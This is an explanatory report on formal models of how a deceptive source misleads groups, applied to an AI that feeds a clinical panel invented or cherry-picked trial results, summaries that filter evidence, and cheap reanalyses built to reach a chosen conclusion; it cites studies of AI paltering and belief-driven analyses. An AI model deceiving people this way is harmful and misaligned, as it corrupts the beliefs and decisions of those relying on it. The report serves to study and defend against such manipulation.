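# How one deceptive AI source can mislead or divide a human group

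## How beliefs form in a network, and what a deceptive source can do to them

Network epistemology is the study of how the pattern of communication in a group affects what its members come to believe. Economists and philosophers of science built most of its models to describe choices such as which seed farmers plant or which drugs doctors prescribe. Some models include a propagandist, an agent that tries to make the others believe something false. The propagandist usually represents a company or a lobby, and few models mention AI. But AI systems now supply groups with evidence, summaries and advice, and a system that steadily favours a false conclusion plays much the same role as the propagandist.

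An advisory panel of ten clinicians, for example, might have to recommend one of two treatments for a disease. The old treatment, A, works half the time. The new one, B, works slightly more often, but nobody on the panel knows that yet. The members try the treatments on their own patients and compare results. They also consult an AI system that searches the literature, but its reports favour A whatever the literature contains. Sometimes it passes on only the disappointing trials of B, and sometimes it invents trials. The damage depends a good deal on how the clinicians learn from one another, and they can reach the wrong answer even without the AI.

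### The standard model

Most of the formal work starts from a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, turned it into a model of scientists choosing between theories, and later work on propaganda builds on his version. Applied to the panel, it runs like this:

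1. Each member starts with a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how probable she thinks it is that B is the better treatment. The simulation draws these numbers at random.
2. A succeeds with probability .5, and everyone knows it. B succeeds with probability .5 + ε, where ε is some small amount. Members know the size of ε but not its sign, so for all they know B succeeds at .5 − ε.
3. In each round every member uses the treatment she currently thinks better (B if her credence is above .5, otherwise A) on n patients, and counts the successes.
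4. She shares the count with her neighbours, the members who have a direct link to her.
5. Everyone updates by Bayes' rule on all the counts they have seen, and the next round begins.

The network structure determines who hears from whom. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone else. In a cycle, the members form a ring, and each hears only from her two neighbors.

Bayes' rule fixes how far a result should move a credence. Write the credence as odds, meaning the credence divided by one minus the credence, so that .5 becomes odds of 1 and .75 becomes odds of 3. Then multiply the odds by how much more probable the result is if B is better than if B is worse. Suppose B succeeds at .55 if it is the better treatment and at .45 if it is the worse one, and a member who gives it to n patients sees k successes. The multiplier is

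$$\frac{.55^{k}\times .45^{\,n-k}}{.45^{k}\times .55^{\,n-k}} = \left(\frac{.55}{.45}\right)^{2k-n}$$

Six successes in ten give an exponent of 2, so the odds on B are multiplied by (.55/.45)², or about 1.49. This raises a member's belief in B from .50 to about .60. Four successes would give an exponent of −2 and lower the same member's belief from .50 to about .40.

This is easier to follow using the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because multiplying becomes adding. Each success with B adds about 0.20 and each failure subtracts about 0.20, so only the surplus of successes over failures matters. Six successes in ten add about 0.40, and so do 51 in a hundred, because both have two more successes than failures. The effect is the same whether a member saw the patients herself or heard about them from a neighbour.

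All this evidence is honest but noisy. With B truly at .55, about half of all batches of ten contain more successes than failures. Another 23% are evenly split and leave beliefs unchanged. The remaining 26% contain more failures than successes. These are spurious results, meaning honest results that happen to support the false conclusion. An average batch still adds 0.20 to a member's log-odds, so a member needs around 23 batches to go from .5 to .99.

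### How a group stops learning

The panel learns nothing from using A, because everyone already knows A's success rate. As long as any member uses B, the panel keeps getting new evidence about it. Once every member's credence in B is below .5, everyone uses A, so they get no more evidence about B and have no reason to change. The simulations can settle in only one other state, where all members are so sure of B (Zollman's cut-off is .9999) that they are very unlikely to change their minds.

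Bala and Goyal proved that in a connected society, where a chain of links joins any two members, everyone ends up with the same payoff in the long run. If the two options have different payoffs, everyone ends up choosing the same one. Whether it is the better one depends on the starting beliefs, the network and how informative the options are.

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers. Their initial credences that a new treatment is better are .33, .49, .51 and .66, so the two above .5 test it. The treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it, each with a result that has probability .4 if the treatment is better and .6 if it is worse. After the four pool their results, their credences are .18, .30, .32 and .46. All are now below .5, so nobody tests the treatment again. The chance of this is .4 × .4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only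 her own result, her credence would have fallen only to about .56 and she would have run another test, which might have corrected the group's mistake.

Something like this may have happened with stomach ulcers. O'Connor and Weatherall (2019), in *False Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science*, recount how the gastroenterologist E.D. Palmer took biopsies from over a thousand patients in 1954 and found no bacteria. The finding was misleading, since stomachs do contain bacteria, but it led a generation of researchers to drop the bacterial theory and work on stomach acid. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory about thirty years later and won a Nobel Prize for it. O'Connor and Weatherall say the case "arguably" fits the model, and that caution seems right.

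In this model, a deceptive source only has to get every member below .5 at the same moment, without making anyone certain of A, because the panel then stops collecting the evidence that could correct it. Suppose the panel's most confident member is at .7. In a round when the honest results come out level, the AI reports an invented trial in which B succeeded in 2 patients out of 10. If the members treat this as they would a colleague's result, it multiplies everyone's odds by 0.30. The most confident member falls to .41, and the others fall lower still. The report wouldn't look absurd, since an honest batch comes out that badly or worse about 3% of the time.

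### Whether fewer links help

In the example of the four researchers, sharing caused the harm. Zollman ran simulations to see how general this was. He compared small groups in three arrangements: a cycle, a complete network, and a wheel, which is a cycle with one member linked to everybody. Over 10,000 runs of each, the cycle reached the right answer most often. The complete network reached it least often but was much faster than the other two. Other researchers now use the term "Zollman effect" for the finding that sparser networks are slower but more often right.

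This happens because a chance run of misleading results reaches everyone at once in a complete network. In a cycle, it reaches only the person who got it and two neighbours, while the rest keep using B and producing evidence about it. Zollman compared a complete six-member network with the most reliable network of that size. After disappointing results for B, four times as many members of the complete network changed treatment. When only one member was still using B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it a round later.

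When Zollman tried every possible network of up to six members, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and less dense networks did better. Inequality in the number of links had no correlation with success, so the well-connected member at the centre of the wheel may not be the problem. Bala and Goyal had given a reason to suspect such members. They showed that an infinitely long line of people, each observing only the person on either side, is certain to find the better option under mild assumptions, but that this is no longer certain if everyone can also observe a small "royal family".

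How much a real panel should worry about this depends on how hard its problem is, and Zollman's was very hard. His B succeeded at a rate of .501, so about 46% of batches of a thousand trials are spurious. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model over a much wider range of settings. With ten members and a thousand trials a round, the gap between the cycle and the complete network was under 2% when B succeeded at .51, and there was no gap from .525 upwards. This makes sense because at .525 only about one batch in twenty is spurious, and a single average batch raises an undecided member's confidence in B past .99.

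Larger groups also have less to gain from sparse links. When Rosenstock and colleagues went back to .501 and simulated a hundred members, the complete network found the right answer in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle found it in every run but took 1,977 rounds. Smaller batches increased the advantage of sparse links, because they are more often misleading. The researchers never saw the effect reverse in this model, but they concluded that it matters only when a small group has weak evidence on a close question, and that many real communities might not be in that situation.

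Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, simulate a related model in which each member makes one trial per round and the options succeed at rates of .50 and .49. After 2,000 rounds, having fewer links improved accuracy only in groups of up to eight. In groups of twelve or more, accuracy was highest when about 35% of the possible links existed, because in very sparse groups the better option didn't spread to everyone in time.

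In groups of 48, a very sparse network and a dense one could both average close to 80% of members correct. In the sparse network, most runs ended with near 80% of members right. In the dense one, everybody was right in about three runs out of four and everybody was wrong in the rest. An average accuracy score would not show this difference, which might matter a great deal to an organisation that can act on only one recommendation.

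Experiments with people give some support to the idea that network structure matters. In *Learning in Networks*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues had subjects guess repeatedly after seeing their neighbours' guesses. Networks with a royal family were more likely to sustain a wrong consensus, and networks made of clusters were more likely to keep diverse beliefs. But fewer links are not always better. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) studies members who learn from the actions of those before them, and finds that a star is the best network in some environments and the complete network is best in others. Zollman (2025) reviews the field in *Beliefs and Social Networks* and concludes that the relationship between network structure and belief is not simple. The presence of a propagandist also affects which networks do better. Rosenstock and colleagues point to models by Bennett Holman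 and Justin Bruner in which biased agents try to sway the group and denser networks do better.

### False consensus, splits and belief that never settles

In the standard model, the only lasting failure is false consensus, where the whole group settles on the false claim. A deceptive source can also aim for two other failures.

A group can split into parts that hold stable, opposed beliefs. This can't last if everyone takes everyone else's evidence at face value, because the members who use B keep producing results until they persuade the rest or are themselves persuaded to give up B. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) changes only that assumption, so that agents discount evidence from people whose credences are far from their own. If they discount steeply enough, the members who prefer A stop learning from the members who use B. They produce no evidence about B themselves,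 so they continue to prefer A.

A group can divide without distrust, even while its members stay in contact, if they see different evidence and share only part of what they believe. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates agents choosing between two historical theories of combustion. Half of them observe how much gas a burning substance takes up, and half observe how its mass changes. They tell each other what they would predict under each theory, but not how strongly they favour either. The gas observers come to favour phlogiston, the old theory that burning releases a substance, and the mass observers favour the oxygen theory. When the agents also share how strongly they favour each theory, both halves settle on oxygen.

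A deceptive source can also keep beliefs from settling. Zollman's simulated groups always reached a resting point, but a source that keeps sending messages can prevent this. For example, a hospital manager might run no trials and learn about B from others. Each round she hears one honest batch of ten, which raises her log-odds for B by 0.20 on average. Every second round the AI sends her a false report of 4 successes in 10, which lowers them by 0.40. The two streams cancel on average, and her log-odds wander. She may favour B for a long time and then A for a long time, and more honest evidence at the same rate won't stop this. If the old treatment stays in use until somebody decides otherwise, the source gets what it was pushing for without convincing anyone. The tobacco industry used this effect when it spread a false sense of controversy to delay policy on smoking.

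### Where an AI can sit in the network

An AI system can reach the panel from several places, and the formal models treat them differently.

A deceptive source can act as an outside reporter, sending evidence to people who have to form a view but gather no evidence themselves, like the hospital manager. This report calls these people listeners. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), a propagandist watches a community of scientists and passes on to policy makers only the real results that favour A. The propagandist has no effect on the scientists, who may well find the truth while the policy makers drift away from it.

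As a member, the AI sends its results to colleagues who run their own tests, so it can change which tests they run. The invented report of 2 in 10 caused harm in this way. A biased member can therefore end the scientists' investigation of a question, whereas a biased outside reporter can mislead its listeners while the scientists keep investigating.

A curator chooses, summarises or orders the evidence that the group sees, and need not report any results of its own. If the ten clinicians read an AI summary of one another's case notes instead of the notes themselves, the panel is still nominally a complete network, but every link now runs through the AI. A curator could also show survival data to half the panel and data on side effects to the other half, which would resemble the setup in which Hallgren and colleagues found a split. Applying their result here assumes that the clinicians, like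 the simulated agents, don't tell each other how strongly they favour each treatment, though members of many panels would.

In all of these positions, "deceptive" describes what the system does. The cause may be its training, its operator's instructions, or false documents planted where the system would retrieve them. The panel receives the same misleading reports in each case, and the formulas take only the reports as input. The cause matters more for detecting or fixing the problem.

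An AI source may differ from the human propagandists in the models. It may have more reach, since every member of the panel, and of many other panels, can consult the same system. It can also produce many reports with little effort, and weak reports can add up on the log-odds scale to a large change in belief. A member who treats ten unremarkable reports, each of 4 successes in 10, as independent goes from a credence of .98 to one of .47. And an AI source can write a separate message for each person, whereas the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model sends every policy maker the same results. Ten clinicians who each received a different account would have to compare notes to notice the differences.

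There is still some reason to carry the models over. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) lists recent work that extends them to networks of language-model agents, including work on how one agent's invented facts spread to others. The assumption that needs care is about the listeners more than the source. Zollman's agents update only on results. They draw no conclusions from a colleague's choice of test, and they never ask why someone is telling them about it, though real clinicians sometimes would.

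People also update their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2025), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, found that their subjects systematically under-reacted to new information, even when everyone could see everyone else's guesses. A real panel would probably shift less after one false report than the figures above suggest, but it might be just as slow to respond to honest results that contradict the report.

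## Misleading a group with true but selected results

An AI source can mislead the people who rely on it without inventing any trials. Some honest trials of treatment B come out badly by chance, and a source that searched the literature could report only those. Anyone who checked its reports against the originals would find them accurate.

### The tobacco strategy

The best-known case is that of the American tobacco industry, which involved no AI. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the publication with the largest circulation in the world, ran an article on the growing evidence that smoking causes cancer. Six months later, doctors finished a study in which mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. The heads of the big American tobacco companies turned to a public relations man, John W. Hill. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific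 Literature*, a review of the industry's record, Hill convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, with a geneticist in charge.

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway reconstructed the campaign from documents released in lawsuits and named it the Tobacco Strategy. Weatherall and colleagues distinguish two parts of it. In selective sharing, the industry promoted other people's real results when they suited it. In 1954, for example, the committee sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. In biased production, the industry paid for its own studies and published only those with favourable results. By then, the companies' internal research had linked smoking to health risks.

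It is hard to tell from the record how much difference any of this made. Smoking was part of the culture, including among doctors and legislators, and the companies gave a lot of money to politicians, so policy might have changed slowly anyway. Weatherall and colleagues built their model partly to get around this problem, since a simulation can run the same history with and without the propagandist.

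### The model

The model adds listeners and one propagandist to a community of scientists who choose between A and B exactly as the clinicians on the panel do. The listeners (the paper calls them policy makers) each hear directly from some of the scientists but influence nobody. They start sceptical of B, with credences drawn at random between 0 and .5, so the average listener starts at .25.

The propagandist sees every scientist's results and, in each round, sends the spurious ones to every listener. The listeners take everything they receive at face value and update on it by Bayes' rule. The propagandist does not change any data or stop anyone from publishing.

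Weatherall and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times and stopped each run when the scientists reached agreement. They left out the runs in which the scientists settled on A, which were never more than 10% of the total, so their results cover only cases where the scientists reached the right answer. For a wide range of settings, every scientist ended more than 99% confident that B was better, while the listeners became nearly certain that A was better. Without the propagandist, the listeners lagged only slightly behind the scientists.

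The size of the effect depends on four things:

- **The share of scientists each listener hears from.** Listeners who heard from more of the community were harder to deceive. This held across all the settings.
- **The effect size.** When B is much better than A, few trials come out against it and the propagandist has little to send.
- **The number of patients per trial, n.** Large trials seldom mislead. At high enough n the propagandist could do almost nothing.
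- **The number of scientists.** More scientists often made things worse. If a listener has time for ten scientists and the field grows from twelve to fifty, she still hears from ten, but the propagandist has four times as many results to pick from.

The fourth result may be surprising, because a bigger research effort would normally seem like protection. It does protect the scientists.

Now suppose the hospital manager hears directly from some of the ten clinicians and gets everything else from an AI, which reads all ten clinicians' results and forwards only the bad ones about B. Suppose also that she treats a forwarded result like any other. If she knew about this selection, she could correct for it.

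### The tug of war

Weatherall and colleagues describe a listener's belief as a tug of war. Write C for her credence in B. On average, one round changes it like this:

$$C_{t+1} = Y_P \times Y_S \times C_t$$

Y_S is the pull from the scientists she hears directly, and it is always above 1. Y_P is the pull from the propagandist, and it is always below 1. Each has the same form:

$$Y_S=\left(\frac{1}{C_t+(1-C_t)X}\right)^{rk}\qquad Y_P=\left(\frac{1}{C_t+(1-C_t)\tilde{X}}\right)^{rz}$$

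The part in brackets is the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies her credence when she sees one typical batch, and the exponent is the number of batches. She hears from k scientists, of whom a fraction r are currently testing B. If everyone is testing B, the propagandist has z spurious results to send, where z is the number of scientists times the chance that a batch is spurious. X and X̃ measure the strength of the evidence from a typical honest batch and a typical spurious batch. With B at .55 and n = 10, X is 0.82 and X̃ is 1.84. If her credence is .25, a typical honest batch multiplies it by 1.16, to .29, and a typical spurious batch multiplies it by 0.61, to .15.

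In the long run, more evidence brings the listener closer to the truth if the product of Y_P and Y_S is above 1, and the propagandist only slows her down. If the product is below 1, each further round of honest research takes her further from the truth, because it also gives the propagandist more to send. Luck matters early on, but the average effect of the evidence grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while random variation grows only with its square root, so the average effect eventually dominates.

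A long scientific debate therefore helps whichever side is winning. This is why the slow, sparse networks that can help scientists find the truth can be bad for the people who listen to those scientists.

The formula is an approximation that works best when beliefs change slowly. It holds the listener's credence fixed while multiplying the batches together, so ten typical honest batches would raise a credence of .25 to above 1, which is impossible. Log-odds avoid this problem and make it easier to find the point where the two sides balance. Weatherall and colleagues don't calculate that point, so the figures below are this report's own calculations, using their settings.

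One unit here is one success or failure with B, worth 0.20 in log-odds. Take B at .55 and n = 10:

1. An average batch has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures. Each scientist the listener hears directly therefore pulls her up by 1 unit per round.
2. About 26% of batches are spurious. These average about 3.5 successes and 6.5 failures, so each one that the propagandist forwards pulls her down by about 3 units.
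3. Averaged over all the scientists in the field, including the 74% whose results the propagandist doesn't use, that comes to about 0.79 units down per scientist.

Only the scientists the listener hears from raise her belief, but the whole field contributes to lowering it. For the two effects to balance, she must hear from about 79% of all the scientists.

Suppose all ten clinicians are using B and the manager hears from five of them. Each round, her credence moves up 5 units and down 7.9, so after three average rounds it has fallen from .25 to about .05. In the same three rounds, clinicians who began undecided and share all their results have passed .99. If she hears from all ten, her credence moves up 10 units and down 7.9 each round, so she learns the truth, but she needs three rounds to pass .5 instead of one.

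The break-even share depends heavily on the size of the trials:

| Patients per trial | Spurious trials | Average excess of failures in a spurious trial | Share of scientists a listener must hear | The same, if no result counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 1.7 | Hearing all of them isn't enough | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 3.0 | 79% | 44% |
| 20 | 25% | 3.8 | 47% | 32% |
| 50 | 20% | 5.0 | 20% | 16% |
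| 100 | 13% | 6.1 | 8% | 8% |

Larger trials make spurious results less common but more convincing. Honest results gain strength faster than spurious ones, so larger trials help the listener overall. A bigger difference between the treatments also helps her. If B succeeds at a rate of .60 instead of .55, the break-even share for trials of ten drops from 79% to about 24%. This fits the simulations in which listeners heard from half of the scientists, where the true belief replaced the false one as B improved.

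The last column of the table concerns a possible weakness in the model. A listener who hears a bad result from both a scientist and the propagandist counts it twice. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic, because repetition does make evidence more influential. When they reran the simulations without the double counting, the results were similar in kind, but the propagandist was weaker, especially against listeners who heard from many scientists.

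Without double counting, the propagandist can add results only from scientists the listener doesn't already hear, and the calculated break-even share for trials of ten falls from 79% to 44%. A listener who hears from everyone is then completely safe, but with double counting and trials of five, even that listener ends up believing the falsehood. The central finding still holds, but when trials are small, much of the propagandist's influence comes from repeating results the listener has already heard.

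### Running studies and hiding most of them

In biased production, by contrast, the propagandist has to generate its own spurious results. It runs honest trials of B with the same methods as everyone else, then reports only the ones that came out badly.

How much a deceptive source can mislead depends heavily on how it divides patients among studies. Suppose it can treat 1,000 patients and treatment B succeeds 55% of the time. If it runs one study of 1,000 patients, the chance of a misleading result is less than one in a thousand, so it will almost certainly have nothing to report. If it runs 1,000 studies of one patient each, about 450 will be failures. It can report only those, and B will appear never to have worked. To cancel that out, a listener would need about 450 average batches of ten patients from honest scientists.

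Between these extremes, splitting the same 1,000 patients into a hundred studies of ten gives about 26 reports with a combined excess of 79 failures. Twenty studies of fifty give about four reports and an excess of 20. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that the propagandist should use the smallest studies it can get away with. In their simulations, propagandists who ran a few good studies could not mislead anyone.

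The same applies to honest scientists whose results a propagandist might use. If a field can collect 100 data points per round and a propagandist is active, its listeners do better when two scientists collect 50 each than when ten collect 10 each. Without a propagandist, the split makes no real difference to them. Weatherall and colleagues point out that academic careers reward many small publications, the arrangement that helps a propagandist most.

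With biased production, but not with selective sharing, extra scientists always help the listeners, because they add honest evidence and give the propagandist nothing new to share.

In a third method, which Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call industrial selection, a company finds scientists whose methods already tend to give results it likes, and funds them so that they produce more. The company doesn't need to hide studies or report them selectively. Weatherall and colleagues describe Holman and Bruner's example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Industry funded studies that measured heartbeats, and these found that the drugs worked very well. Later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs substantially increased them. An AI system that helped decide which projects got money could have the same effect, and could also promote the results.

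### Selection compared with fraud

Weatherall and colleagues argue that selective sharing can work better than biased production, particularly when the field is large and the question is hard. It is certainly cheaper, because if each trial has a sample size of ten, a propagandist would have to run as many trials as the entire field to produce the same number of misleading results itself. People might also ignore its studies because of who paid for them.

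They say that selection often beats outright fraud too, but they didn't simulate fraud. Their argument is about cost and the risk of getting caught. In the model, an undetected fake would be more powerful than any real result, because its author could make it as damning as he liked. Selection's advantage is that a fact-checker who looks at each claim will find nothing wrong.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. In some conversations, the AI was instructed to argue that the theory was true. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was free to lie, it raised belief by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and a version without safeguards raised it by about 14. With instructions to use only accurate arguments, the increase was 4.6 points.

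So fabrication was more persuasive, but the gap is smaller than it appears from these numbers. In about 15% of the conversations under the truthful instructions, the model didn't really argue for the conspiracy, and belief fell by 14 points on average. When it did argue for the conspiracy, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's when that model could lie. Despite the instructions, about 6% of its claims were clearly false, but belief also rose by about 5 points in the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression.

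It is probably hard to mislead people about conspiracy theories using only selected true facts, because almost all of the theories were false and few true facts support them. On a close medical question, a quarter of the real trials might support the wrong answer, so a selective source would have much more evidence to choose from.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides weaker evidence in the same direction. Human and AI persuaders tried to talk people into an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. After adjusting for other tactics, the odds of success were 1.58 times as high when the persuader made technically true but misleading statements. This is only a correlation, and the judges often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

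### What cheap AI changes

The model assumes a propagandist who sees every result in every round. No press office reads everything published in a field, but an AI system could come close, so in this respect the model probably describes an AI source better than it describes the tobacco companies it was meant for.

AI could also reduce the number of scientists that people hear from directly. If the manager stops talking to the clinicians because the AI's summaries are quicker, her share falls to zero, which is below every break-even point in the table. The AI could then mislead her even if honest trials were large and spurious results were rare.

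In the original model, a result reaches a listener at most twice, but an AI source can write up one disappointing trial as a news item, a summary, a case discussion and an answer to a question. If the listener doesn't realise that five accounts describe the same trial, she counts each spurious result five times. With trials of fifty patients, she would then need to hear from about 98% of scientists, instead of 20%, to offset these results.

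AI may change biased production the most, because an AI source can produce new results without treating any patients, by reanalysing existing data in a different way. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but told them to hold opposite beliefs about the answer. Nobody told the agents to reach a particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one.

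The agents often reached opposite conclusions anyway. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the gap between the two camps was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The camps got nearly identical results in the first round of analysis, but their results diverged as they chose what to try next, and diverged further when they picked which result to report. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with people's attitudes.

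An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and a majority of a human expert panel passed 78% of the ones they checked. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a thousand would cost about $1,680.

This weakens one of the listeners' main protections in the model, which is that random noise shrinks as trials include more patients. These agents disagreed because they made different choices about which data to include and what to adjust for, and a bigger dataset doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of those choices.

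The effect of a stated belief by itself is less clear. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested two coding agents and found that a stated belief hardly changed their estimates. The share of clearly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for the first agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the second, with overlapping margins of error in both cases. The belief mostly changed what the first agent concluded from its estimates.

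*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran almost 5,000 AI analyses and also found that a hint about whether the hypothesis was plausible had a modest effect. Explicit instructions to look for support had a much larger effect. Across three datasets, the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the strongest such instructions than with a sceptical prompt.

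A deceptive operator would presumably use explicit instructions. Under the strongest instructions, 57% of the analyses failed an automated audit, compared with 23% under neutral ones, but the auditor could read the full record of each analysis, which a listener normally can't. An operator who pays a couple of dollars per analysis can also afford to discard more than half of them.

Other people's use of AI may also give a selective source more results to choose from. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes large numbers of papers based on one public American health survey. Each links a single factor to a single condition, without the usual corrections for false discoveries. People can write such papers without wanting to mislead anyone about a particular treatment, but the papers still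 add to the spurious results that someone else can forward.

One study suggests that AI systems may not behave like the propagandist unless somebody makes them. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 language models three facts in favour of a decision and three against it, and asked for a summary. Some prompts added an institutional goal, such as getting more people to sign up. The models hardly ever left anything out, and still included more than 98% of the unfavourable facts. But favourable facts tended to come earlier, and the wording became kinder to the institution's aim.

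That is a milder kind of distortion than the model assumes. But six facts fit easily into a summary, so the models didn't have to omit any. A system that searches hundreds of trials has to omit most of them and might well choose differently. The experiment is also weak evidence about a system whose operator has told it to filter.

### How much the model can prove

Weatherall and colleagues claim that their model gives "how-potentially" information, meaning that it is realistic enough to explore processes that might really occur. They reject the idea that it shows only how something could possibly happen, as people often say of very simplified models. They accept that modelling alone can't establish that the Tobacco Strategy delayed regulation. But they argue that the model and the historical record support each other, because the documents show what the industry did and the simulations show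 that such tactics can work even on listeners who reason perfectly from what they see.

This seems reasonable for tobacco. It is harder to say the same about AI because no comparable archive shows an AI source misleading a profession for decades. The experiments provide some of the missing evidence, but they measure only single conversations and single analyses. The break-even figures can help identify what makes a listener vulnerable, but they don't predict how many real hospital managers an AI would fool.

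Another objection is that the model leaves out most of what scientists do. The scientists in it ask one question, and every piece of evidence is a count of successes and failures. Schöppl, in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, calls this picture "overly flat" and adds that the way these scientists choose what to test makes sense mainly in special cases such as drug trials. The clinicians' problem is one of those cases, but many other questions that people ask an AI are not.

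The tobacco industry supported a researcher whose sound work showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. The work contained nothing false about cigarettes, but it helped the industry by giving people another explanation for the disease. The simple model can't represent this tactic because its only evidence is successes and failures of B.

Schöppl uses a framework called NormAN, short for normative argument exchange across networks, in which facts bear on a question in different ways. In one example, the question is whether a patient has lung cancer. An abnormal X-ray suggests that she does, but tuberculosis could also explain the X-ray, so learning that she has tuberculosis makes cancer less likely. A source could mislead people about her cancer by truthfully telling them that she has tuberculosis.

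For the main simulations, Schöppl used a more abstract problem with nine pieces of evidence and put 30 agents in a sparse network. The agents look for evidence and pass it on, one argument at a time. They all reason perfectly and know how every fact bears on the question. Schöppl then replaced a quarter of them with agents that serve an industry by either misleading or obfuscating. Misleading agents look at all the evidence privately and share only the facts that happen to point the wrong way. Obfuscating agents look for the least informative facts and spread them.

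Misleading agents did more harm, roughly doubling the group's average error between steps 10 and 50 of the simulation, even though about a fifth of the runs contained no misleading facts for them to share. Obfuscating agents raised error and disagreement from about step 10 by filling the conversation with facts that didn't help settle the question. These averages include the beliefs of the industry's own agents, so they probably somewhat overstate the harm to everyone else.

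NormAN differs most from the simpler model in what happens later, when the group tends to recover. There are only nine facts to find, and hearing one of them again changes nothing. Once the industry's agents have shared the misleading facts, they have nothing left to add, while the others go on finding the rest. In the model by Weatherall and colleagues, every round produces new spurious results, and a losing listener never recovers.

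If the manager asks an AI source about one patient with a fixed set of test results, it will run out of misleading facts. If she asks about a treatment that hundreds of teams are studying, it won't run out, and an AI that can reanalyse public data for a couple of dollars can keep adding more. A group that would eventually recover may have to decide before then. In Schöppl's simulations, a panel that had to vote at step 30 would do so with an average error about twice what it should have been.

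## A member of the group that never changes its message

The listeners in the tobacco model influence nobody. A source that belongs to the group can do more damage, because its colleagues act on its reports and then share their own results and opinions with one another.

### A colleague with inflated results

From the 1940s, American doctors prescribed the synthetic oestrogen diethylstilbestrol (DES) to prevent miscarriages. By 1954, over 2,000 women had taken part in four randomised trials. None supported the treatment, and the largest found that it increased miscarriages. Doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year throughout the 1960s.

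Holman and Bruner (2015) argue in *The problem of intransigently biased agents* that the drug companies' marketing explains most of this. Sales representatives visited doctors repeatedly, and nothing a doctor told them could change their message. Until 1969, a free handbook with information supplied by the manufacturers listed DES for threatened miscarriages without mentioning the contrary evidence.

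Their model puts a source like this into a group like Zollman's, except that nobody knows either drug's success rate in advance. The doctors estimate both rates from the results they have seen and prescribe the drug that looks better. The company tests only its own drug, inflates the results, and shares them with every doctor. If the drug cures 50% of patients and the bias is .03, the company's reports average a 53% cure rate. The doctors give these results the same weight as their own.

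Suppose the rival drug cures 51% and every doctor starts out knowing that it is better. They all prescribe it, so only the company still reports on its own drug. The doctors' estimate of that drug gradually rises towards 53% until one of them switches to it. Her honest results average 50% and help lower the estimate. Once enough doctors have switched and switched back, the company is again the only one reporting on its drug and the cycle restarts, so the group never settles permanently on the better drug.

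A short calculation shows how much honest testing the group needs. Assume that all batches are the same size and that the doctors have the rival drug's rate about right. If d doctors are testing the company's drug, its apparent success rate is

$$p+\frac{b}{d+1}$$

where p is the true rate and b is the bias. With one honest tester this is .515, which is still above .51. With two it is exactly .51. So in a complete network of six doctors, about two must be giving patients the worse drug at any time, which leaves 67% using the better one. In Holman and Bruner's simulations the figure was 63%, averaged over the last 1,000 of 2,000 rounds.

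When they arranged the six doctors in a wheel, the figure fell to 42%. A doctor on the rim hears from just three colleagues, so each honest test reaches fewer people and more doctors have to repeat it. This is the opposite of Zollman's finding that sparse networks are more reliable.

Adding links is therefore one remedy, but it has the drawback that some doctors must always use the worse drug to limit the company's influence. It also fails if the bias is large. At a bias of .08, the company's drug would still appear to cure 51.1% of patients even if all six doctors tested it. In the simulations with fixed links and this bias, doctors almost never came to prescribe the better drug.

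An AI member could produce more reports than the company in the model, which shares one batch per round. If the source shares k batches per round with bias b, and the better treatment's true advantage is g, the group needs k(b/g − 1) honest testers to offset them. With a bias of .03 and an advantage of .01, offsetting each batch takes two doctors, so three batches a round would require all six.

### Letting members choose whom to trust

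The second remedy drops the rule that everyone must take every source equally seriously. Each doctor starts with a random number of points for each source, including herself, and a source's share of her points determines how heavily she counts its results. When a batch arrives, she calculates a t-score, which measures how far the result is from what she expected, relative to ordinary chance variation. The source's points then change by

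$$\Lambda\,(1.96-|t|)$$

where Λ is a positive constant. Results close to her expectations earn the source points. Results so far off that chance would produce them less than 5% of the time cost it points.

With the same bias of .08 that had almost always misled doctors in the fixed network, doctors now prescribed the better drug 80% of the time. Often, every doctor ended up ignoring the company and giving roughly equal weight to everyone else. Larger batches and, more surprisingly, a larger bias both helped, because they make exaggeration easier to detect.

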